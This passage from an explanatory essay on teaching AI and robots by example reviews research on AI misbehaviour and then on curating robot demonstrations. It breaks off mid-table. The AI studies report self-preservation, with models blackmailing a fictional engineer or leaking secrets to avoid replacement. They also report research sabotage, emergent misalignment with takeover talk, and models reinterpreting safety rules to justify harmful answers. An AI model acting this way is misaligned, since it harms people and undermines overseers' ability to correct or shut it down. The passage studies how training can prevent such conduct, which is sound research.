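The first model preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

But the documents might have done this without any help from the conversations, since a model that trains on many pages about American culture may become more pro-American anyway. Li and colleagues checked this with models that had trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, and these showed the values less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment and calculated how much the combination adds:

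T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Here T is how often a model expresses the value. Suppose it does so 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% after the cheese conversations, 60% after the documents and 80% after both. The conversations alone add 5 points and the documents alone add 20, so the total would be 65% if the effects simply added up. The formula gives the remaining 15 points, which are due to combining the two.

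Baines and colleagues ran this test on six models for both values. The result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. A Llama model gained 16 points for American values and nothing measurable for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse, gaining 20 points for affordability. They conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size. However, they trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials.

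### An agent that expects to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In a test called agentic misalignment, a language model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this, for example by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

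The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with a single question and reply, so they looked nothing like the test. In the main comparison, each reply came with written-out reasoning based on the specification. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, first as Li and colleagues reported it and then as Baines and colleagues measured it on the same released models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Re-measured |
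|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the specification | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with worked reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents first, then the same conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The independent figures also show a large advantage for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the advantage over worked reasoning alone is about three points in these figures, rather than seven.

With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do equally well. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to 80,000, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents, provided the conversations included worked reasoning. They accept that their method may add little for developers who train extensively on reasoning, although this test can't show whether that's true, because the model scored almost perfectly both with and without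 the documents.

### When a few examples point the other way

A developer's training data will usually contain some examples that contradict the specification. Baines and colleagues replaced part of the fine-tuning data with contrary replies. When 2% of the replies were contrary, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% if it had been trained on the documents and from 44% to 65% if it had not, so the documents still helped. At 20% contrary replies, the model trained on the documents was back at 67%, about its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the replies were contrary.

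The researchers then designed a fictional setting where they could control every example. An AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Its motive is either to hire the cheapest crew or to follow a charter, which gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had few voyages that year. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same choice.

A model trained beforehand on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of new cases where the two motives disagreed. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%. After the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 46%. In conversation, though, the first model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

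The 164 examples were only 2% of the total, but they were the only informative demonstrations, because the other 98% fitted both motives. In Bayesian terms, the documents set the prior and these examples updated it. For the walk to the door, a single informative demonstration was enough to make the goal almost certain. The result may therefore be as much evidence that the documents provide a weak prior as that the method is fragile.

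The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the examples left out. In another experiment, the documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of the documents contained worked cases of these two clauses, and the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions. Descriptions seem to work best alongside demonstrations, which is a problem for conduct that a developer can't demonstrate.

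These are mostly single training runs in simple invented settings. Baines and colleagues expect that the leading developers have better methods than the published ones.

### Correct conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic describes its own attempts in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the training data, because nearly all the safety examples were chats in which the model had no tools.

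Researchers first had Claude write scenarios that resembled the test, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved correctly. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the assistant's replies, for example to think carefully about its role, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so only its effect on the replies remained. This reduced misconduct to about 3%.

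The replies in both sets avoided the misconduct but handled it differently. In one reply written without the instruction, a ship-repair assistant that could have sabotaged a competing system wrote mostly about the competitor's safety failures and rejected sabotage in a sentence near the end. In a reply written with the instruction, an assistant that could have falsified performance data listed its obligations, acknowledged that the measure was unfair and looked for a proper way to object.

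The most efficient examples were the least like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, and the assistant is never in a position to blackmail anyone. In one, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automatic defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and says that the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. It took 3 million tokens of such advice to reduce misconduct to about 1%, compared with about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test.

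The researchers then left out individual steps in preparing the advice. Misconduct rose to 2% when Claude didn't rewrite the user's messages, a difference within the margin of error. Without Claude's rewriting of the final replies to fit the constitution, misconduct rose to 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the advice format did little without the rewritten replies.

This is good evidence that two sets of examples with equally correct conduct can teach very different lessons. It is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference, because rewriting a reply can also change its tone, its thoroughness and the advice itself. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain why several of their methods work. They also tested their own company's models, using training data and systems that outsiders can't reproduce exactly.

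The comparison with a released model supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This evidence is weaker because the two models differ in many other ways.

The better answers, including the reasons they give, are still examples rather than instructions, because a well-behaved assistant could have written them. A language model acts by writing, so a demonstration for it can include a reason along with the action, unlike a demonstration of silently walking round a rug.

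### Reasons in stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe a character's thinking as well as its actions, so they too give reasons for the behaviour. Training on a large collection of both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

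OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, had a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The documents included the AIs' reasons. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the copies still differed on questions that resembled the documents, but showed no consistent difference on more realistic tests of chat and work as an agent.

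The two studies may not contradict each other. OpenAI's documents described invented scenarios rather than a specification for the model itself. The researchers also deliberately left out safety training, so the documents had no examples of good conduct to accompany them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents alone also had much less effect than documents and examples together.

Other researchers at OpenAI report that good conduct can spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including ones outside the training domains. But reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts, so this is not direct evidence about learning from examples. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was assessing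 its own model.

### Does it matter which reason the model learns?

Li and colleagues compared three specifications that shared five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many more detailed ones. They looked in particular for cases where a model reinterpreted its rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5's rate was 20% with only the rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Qwen3's rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

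Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found hardly any benefit from explaining rules to a model. They wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. All three told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The first gave no reasons, and the second said that the rules applied because they were in the constitution. The third derived the other four rules from the rule to favour America. For example, the model was to avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American systems.

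Training combined documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning. The model trained on the third constitution learned that constitution's reasons at least well enough to give them, and it explained its choices by citing their benefits for America. But the three models differed little in tests of misconduct and honesty.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b answered 8% of such requests harmfully before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models trained on the constitutions reached only 60% after 60 steps, but had caught up by 120. The reason given for the rules again made little difference.

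The training on rules did affect how the models justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv (an improvised knife) is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model's reasoning included such an argument in 34% of its harmful answers. The models could still cite the rule against harm but had learned to interpret it narrowly.

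These results don't refute Li and colleagues. A national interest in public trust is a remote reason for avoiding harm, and it does little to help a model judge whether a request is harmful. Explanations of what each rule protects might help more. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, and they then rewarded it directly for breaking the rules, which is a much harder test than an unfamiliar situation. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would withstand rewards for misconduct either.

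### Narrow examples that teach broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can also teach a general lesson that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. Afterwards, when asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes said that it wanted to take over the world or was willing to harm people. A version trained on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

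The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be an assistant that harms its users". Nothing in them favours the broad rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why models generalise so widely.

Researchers also disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

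Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 openly available models with 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. They counted a difference between the two versions of a model as emergent misalignment only if it was statistically significant. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 other models showed it on both training runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters.

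Other researchers easily find emergent misalignment in much smaller models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts about other subjects, respectively.

The choice of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but showed it at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. A model may generalise more easily to harming people from dangerous medical advice than from a flaw in a program. The kind of misconduct also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports earlier findings that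 insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice tends to produce directly harmful recommendations.

Models appear to learn to write insecure code before their general conduct deteriorates. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during 40 steps of training and tested each copy's skill at writing insecure code and its general conduct. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8, and its conduct deteriorated only after that. Across all seven runs in which conduct deteriorated, the last copy saved before the deterioration had 93% of the skill on average. Stopping early is therefore a practical remedy, but a developer has to test for general misconduct during training to know when to stop.

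Another apparent remedy depended largely on the length of the answers used in training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even when it was trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and further risky examples could misalign the model again. They worked mainly with a single model and consider the effect real but very sensitive to superficial differences like this.

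### An instruction that changes the lesson

Sometimes a developer needs a model to learn a skill, such as programming, from flawed examples without learning the flaws. Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, propose changing the requests in the examples and leaving the flawed answers as they are. One of them, by Wichers and colleagues, gives the example of code that passes the one test provided and fails on everything else. During training, Wichers and colleagues add an instruction to the request, telling the model to write such code. The instruction is absent when people use the model.

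When the prompt includes the instruction, the user has asked for the flawed code. The examples then fit the rule "do as the user says", so they do less to teach the model to write such code unasked.

The loss function for behavioural cloning suggests how this could work. When the prompt asks for flawed code, the model is already likely to give the flawed answer, so the answer adds little to the loss and training changes the model far less. On a similar principle, Wichers and colleagues try several instructions on the model before training and keep the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour.

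Kutasov and colleagues mention a reversed version of this method, in which they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before good replies. They found that this reduced misconduct further. The same reasoning may explain the result, since the instruction makes a good reply less likely to begin with and training then has more to change.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, applied the method to emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it reduced the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. But the model had still learned the misconduct. When it had been trained with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misaligned answers back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought them back to some degree, perhaps because any mention of writing code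 resembled the training examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists further limits. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, two of six models became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. Dubiński and colleagues found that three remedies used in practice reduced misconduct, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary requests could easily miss the remaining misconduct.

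## How can one check that an example shows what was intended?

It is often cheaper to look for faults in the examples before training than to look for bad behaviour afterwards. Suppose the person has recorded 20 walks to the door. Four kinds of fault could mislead the robot:

- She made a mistake, such as cutting a corner of the rug.
- She reached the door in a way that the robot shouldn't copy, such as stepping over the sleeping cat.
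- She and the robot had different information. She may have gone round wet varnish that doesn't show on camera, or a sofa may have hidden a shorter route from her but not from the robot.
- Something irrelevant was there every time, such as the wall beside her.

### Outcomes, reviewers and agreement

Software can discard recordings that don't end at the door. This catches mistakes that spoil the result, but a walk with any of the four faults can still end at the door. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used only successful demonstrations, yet their robots often improved when some of these demonstrations were removed. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) points out that automatic checks also make mistakes.

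A person or a language model can instead compare each recording with a written standard. A reviewer will notice the cat if the standard covers it, and perhaps even if it doesn't. Anthropic combines this kind of review with repair by having Claude rewrite sample replies to fit its constitution. However, reviewers may disagree about what counts as good, a problem that *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) raises. Reviewers may also reward skill that makes little difference to the learner. In simulated tasks, Agia and colleagues found that the demonstrations with the best human quality ratings didn't always produce the best robots.

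A third check is to have several people do the task and look for disagreement. If only one of them steps over the cat, that is probably her own quirk. But the check misses habits that everyone shares, and it can make a legitimate alternative look like a mistake. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, a 2026 study of puzzles in which people infer a rule from examples, gives an example of misleading agreement. On one puzzle, 71 people gave one of a few common wrong answers, while only 54 gave the right one.

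### Asking a blind reader

A demonstrator is likely to see her intended goal in an example because she already knows what it is. In a blind-reader test, a person or model that doesn't know the goal states it from the example alone, and the demonstrator compares this answer with what she intended. The students who watched robot videos in Xu and Wu's study were in a similar position to the blind reader, although the study was about the instructions they then wrote.

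*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to this one, using 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three AI models to state the rule as well as solve the puzzles, and collected rules that people had written in an earlier study. Raters then compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended.

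In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest objects, with ties settled by the number that stood for each colour. This rule also fitted every example. When the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct answers from Gemini and OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because raters couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers.

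The method Beger and colleagues used to test solvers can also test the examples. If a reader states an unintended rule that fits every grid, the examples don't exclude it. The designers of that puzzle could exclude it by adding a grid in which the top object is the largest.

A blind reader should also receive the example in the same form as the learner. People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they could not have noticed a pattern in the numbers that stood for colours. For the walk to the door, the reader should see the robot's camera images.

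A reader may give a wrong answer even when the example is sound. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that people often infer a simpler rule than the target, so it helps to check whether the reader's rule fits the examples. A right answer can also mislead, because it may come from general knowledge rather than from the example. Someone who watches a person walk round a rug may say "keep off the rug", although "keep to the wall" fits equally well. Asking for every goal that fits, rather than the most likely one, reduces this problem.

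Comparing the answer with the target also requires judgement. When four of Beger and colleagues' raters classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Even puzzles designed to have one clear rule need checking. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) describes 1,600 computer-generated puzzles. A manual review found that 6.2% of the initial versions applied their rule inconsistently or had ambiguous examples.

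### Counting what the examples cover

A coverage table shows which combinations of features the examples include. Suppose the 20 walks took place in different rooms:

| | She keeps to the wall | She leaves the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Rug in the room | 12 | 0 |
| No rug | 3 | 5 |

In the eight rooms without a rug, she took the shortest route, which happened to follow the wall in three of them. The other five walks rule out "always keep to the wall". But "keep off the rug" and "keep to the wall if there is a rug" both fit all 20 walks. The two goals lead to different routes only in a room where staying off the rug means leaving the wall. The table has no walks in such a room, and adding a hundred more to the other three cells wouldn't distinguish the goals.

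The room with the rug pushed against the wall fills the gap, provided she goes round the rug across the open floor. If she left the wall and walked over the rug, the walk would count towards the same cell but contradict the target. Whoever makes the table therefore has to look at what happened in the walks in each cell as well as count them.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how closely two features go together in a set of demonstrations:

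score = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H(u) is the entropy of feature u, the uncertainty about its value in bits. I(u, v) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the table above, it is 0.48. Adding one walk in the empty cell lowers it to 0.28, and adding four lowers it to 0.10. A robot that compares goals by Bayes' rule may need only one such walk, but a cloner may need more, because that walk is only one of 21 in its training data.

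Xing and colleagues used a real robot arm to test the effect of combinations missing from the demonstrations. They fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on demonstrations that showed one object only from camera A and another only from camera B. When the robot was given the instruction for the second object but the view from camera A, it often went for the first object. It succeeded in 20% of attempts with the missing combinations. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras, it succeeded in 75% and no longer went for the wrong object. The original two combinations were still missing, so the demonstrations didn't strictly rule out the old mistake. The model had apparently learned from the third object that the camera didn't matter.

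More variety can also do harm. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. One model's success rate with new combinations of task and position fell to zero, because the model could now tell the task from the camera position.

The table covers only the features that somebody thought to list. Each added yes-or-no feature also doubles the number of cells, so ten features give 1,024, far too many for 20 walks to fill. Checking the features two at a time is more practical, because the 45 pairs have only 180 cells in total and each walk fills 45 of them. The table also doesn't show which feature is incidental. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) notes that a background pattern may be a misleading cue in one setting and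 part of the task in another.

### Scoring demonstrations automatically

Robot builders often have hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, too many to review by hand. Many use data curation, in which software scores the demonstrations and keeps only the best. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, present a method called DemInf, which favours demonstrations where the situation predicts the action:

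I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain an action is once the situation is known. Suppose the person turns left half the time and right half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit. If she always turns away from a rug that the camera can see, H(A | S) is 0 and the result is 1 bit. If she is avoiding wet varnish that doesn't show on camera, her turns can't be predicted from the robot's data, so H(A | S) is also 1 bit and the result is 0. The formula gives a low score to demonstrators who act on information that the learner lacks. The H(A) term keeps it from favouring someone who does the same thing in every situation.

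DemInf compresses situations and actions into short lists of numbers, then estimates each step's contribution from the distances to similar steps in the data. It averages the contributions over each demonstration because scoring steps separately would risk discarding essential ones, such as the gripper closing, whose timing is hard to predict.

In a simulated task of moving a can, robots trained on DemInf's selection did over 10% better than those trained on all the demonstrations. With a real robot putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the half DemInf selected, though that half worked much better than a random half. Hejna and colleagues warn that their method can favour long pauses, which are easy to predict but achieve nothing. DemInf also can't detect an incidental feature, because a wall that is always there when she turns predicts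 her turns as well as the rug does.

A designer can also prevent the information problem by showing the demonstrator less. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid some of the task information from experts, who then had to explore. Learners that cloned these experts did better on new tasks than learners that cloned fully informed experts, both in video games and in peg insertion with a real robot. In their theoretical analysis, the error grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of task information the expert has and m is the number of tasks demonstrated, so halving the expert's information helps as much as doubling the number of tasks.

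Simpler scores measure how smooth or long a movement is. Bedi tested seven scores in a small simulator after adding faults to 40% of the demonstrations. In one test, the arm dropped the object on the way to the goal in the faulty demonstrations. A smoothness score ranked a correct demonstration above a faulty one 24% of the time, worse than chance, because it did not account for where the arm and object went. A score that compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, including the positions they passed through, ranked the correct one higher 86% of the time. Training on the demonstrations selected by this second score raised the robot's success rate from 36.0% to 48.0%, compared with 62.7% for training on correct demonstrations alone.

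In a follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi found that the scores can depend on an irrelevant feature, the length of the recording. Faulty recordings ran for 500 steps and correct ones for about 325, and five scores separated them perfectly. After Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, two of the five did no better than chance. A robot trained on the demonstrations kept by the score that then detected the fault best succeeded in only 13.3% of attempts, while one trained on those kept by a weaker detector succeeded in 90.0%. These success rates are hard to interpret because every score kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations and only 16 were correct, so even a perfect score would have kept 44 faulty ones.

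A more sophisticated score can also depend on length in a way that isn't obvious. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes a measure of smoothness based on the frequencies in a robot arm's path. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, prove that this measure equals the squared number of time steps multiplied by the average squared distance from a fixed point. Shuffling the positions would therefore make the path very jerky without changing the score. On one task, ranking by this score was almost identical to ranking by length (correlation 0.999).

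### Estimating the effect of one demonstration

Agia and colleagues' method, CUPID, estimates how the robot's performance would change if a particular demonstration were missing. Retraining the robot without each demonstration in turn would take too long, so CUPID uses an *influence function*, an estimate of how a slight change in one example's weight in training would affect the result:

J(without d) − J(with all) ≈ −Ψ(d) / n

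J is the policy's average score, where a successful run counts as 1 and a failed run as −1. Ψ(d) is the rate at which J changes as demonstration d receives more weight, and n is the number of demonstrations. A negative Ψ(d) means that the robot should do better without d. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it 25 to 100 times.
2. For each action in these runs, estimate how much each demonstrated action made it more or less likely.
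3. Add up these effects for each demonstration, with a plus sign for successful runs and a minus sign for failed ones.
4. Discard the demonstrations with the lowest totals.

In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a larger container. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

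CUPID also produced the bookshelf result described earlier, raising the success rate from 44% to 84%. DemInf hardly helped there because it gave higher ratings to the horizontal pulls, which were more predictable but had become associated with the white background. In both tests, CUPID identified the fault from runs in which the fault caused failures. If the robot had been tested only with the original bin, sliding would have looked fine.

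These tasks had a clear fault for CUPID to find. Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that curation helps less when demonstrators merely differ in skill. They used 300 successful demonstrations of putting a nut on a peg, given by six people of varying skill. Robots trained on all 300 succeeded in 79.7% of attempts, and robots trained on the 225 that CUPID ranked highest succeeded in 82.0%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. None of the selections they tested, on this task or a second one, was significantly better than using all the demonstrations.

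CUPID's rankings also varied a lot when Xu and colleagues repeated the scoring with three separately trained policies, with correlations between the rankings of only 0.16 to 0.31. They used their own version of CUPID, though, and Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration of this task made the robot perform worse.

Reported gains can depend on how researchers test the robot. When Xu and colleagues trained on only the shortest 75% of the demonstrations, the success rate at first seemed to rise from 76.7% to 86.7%. That comparison used the best version of each policy found during training, with 50 test runs per version. When they tested the final versions with 200 runs each, the success rate was 79.5% with the shorter demonstrations and 80.5% with the full set.

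### Does better performance mean the right goal?

The person's goal enters CUPID's calculation only through the score for each run. Suppose she walks round the rug in 15 recordings and carelessly crosses it in five. Suppose also that a run counts as successful if the robot reaches the door. The route across the rug is shorter and gives the robot fewer chances to go wrong, so training on the five careless walks may improve its score. If so, CUPID would keep the mistakes and discard some of the careful walks. Preferring short recordings would have the same effect, because the detour takes longer.

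If touching the rug counted as failure, CUPID would tend to do the opposite. Selecting for performance therefore selects for the target only as far as the success score captures it. The score captured it in the bookshelf test, since nobody wanted the stacked book to fall. With the recycling bin, sliding and lifting counted equally as success. If the owner had wanted the bin to stay on the floor because it was full, curation would have removed the demonstrations that showed this.

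This limitation is awkward, since people often use demonstrations because they can't write down everything they want. A rough success score can still help remove obvious failures, but filtering heavily with it may also remove details that only the demonstrations conveyed.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each demonstration by how much it helps the policy predict the actions in a separate set of validation demonstrations. A few carefully checked walks could then represent the intended behavior, including its manner, without anyone having to define success. But if all of these walks follow the wall, nothing in the scoring favors a demonstration that leaves it.

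### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Flawed demonstrations can still be useful if the learner gives them less weight. In behavioural cloning, a confidence c between 0 and 1 can multiply each term of the loss:

loss = −Σ c × log π(a | s)

A careless step across the rug might get a confidence score of 0.1 and so count a tenth as much as a careful step. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) found that imitation improved significantly even when people gave confidence scores to only a small share of the demonstrations.

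Other methods reduce the need for labels further. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) trains a policy with provisional weights, then adjusts the weights after evaluating the policy, for instance against a partial ranking of the demonstrations. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022) reuses confidence labels from a related environment where they are easier to collect. Estimated weights can be wrong when most of the demonstrations are poor, because the method may start to treat the poor majority as the standard (*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*).

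Rankings require less of the person, who only has to say which of two walks is better. The learner looks for a reward function that makes her rankings likely, usually by applying the softmax formula to the two walks. If a reward function gives the careful walk a total of −6 and the careless one −7, the formula gives a 73% chance that she will prefer the careful one. Because the learner infers a reward instead of copying actions, it may find a better route than any she demonstrated. People also make mistakes in ranking, and *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) describes a method called SSRR that tries to limit the harm from those mistakes.

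Weights and rankings indicate which walks are better but not why. If the walks she ranks highest also stay closest to the wall, the learner may infer that she cares about staying close to it.

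## How can one check what the learner took from the examples?

A robot can learn the wrong goal even from careful examples, so it makes sense to check what it learned as well as the examples themselves. A robot that infers goals by Bayes' rule can begin this check itself, because it already has a probability for each candidate goal.

### Has the robot seen enough?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stopping rule based on *regret*. Regret is the reward that the person loses because the robot follows its own policy instead of the best one for her goal. The robot has seen enough when

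P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

Here ε is the largest regret she will tolerate and α is the confidence she requires. The robot doesn't know her reward function, so it can't calculate its actual regret. After each new demonstration, it does this instead:

1. It draws many reward functions at random from the posterior, so that probable ones turn up more often.
2. It works out the best policy for the most probable reward function. This is the policy it would use.
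3. It calculates the regret of that policy under each reward function it drew.
4. It sorts these regrets and finds the α quantile. If α is 0.95, that is the value with 95% of the regrets at or below it. If the quantile is no higher than ε, the robot stops asking for demonstrations.

A limited sample can make the quantile look too low, so the robot picks a value slightly further up the list. With 1,000 samples, it would use the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th.

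Regret in points is hard to interpret, because multiplying every reward by ten makes it ten times as large without changing what the person prefers. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide it by the regret of a policy that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

V is the expected total reward of each policy. A score of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance.

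They tested the rule in four simulated domains: a grid with coloured squares, a road with traffic, a spacecraft landing on the moon, and a route to a goal past a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. Under the validation rule, it sets aside every few demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all of those. The measure of accuracy was the F1 score:

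F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of times the robot correctly declared that it had seen enough, and FP is the number of times it declared this too early. FN is the number of times it kept asking although its regret was already acceptable. A perfect score is 1.

On the grid and the road, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same only because the last few demonstrations were alike, as when someone keeps repeating the walk in the first room. The validation rule's F1 scores were not significantly different from the regret rule's, but it needed more demonstrations because it couldn't learn from the ones it set aside. In the other two domains, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

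Eleven people then taught robots on the grid and the road, without knowing which rule was in use. With the regret rule, they had to demonstrate actions in 22% of the situations on the grid and 25% on the road, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. They also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations with human teachers than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people choose informative examples, while the simulations chose them at random.

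### Confidence about the rug

Suppose the robot has to cross the second room, where the rug lies along the wall, and its policy is to go round the rug. The person tolerates a regret of one step and requires a confidence of 0.95. The earlier probabilities give these results:

| Goal | Regret of going round the rug | Probability after the first walk | Probability after the second walk |
|---|---|---|---|
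| A: reach the door | 2 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
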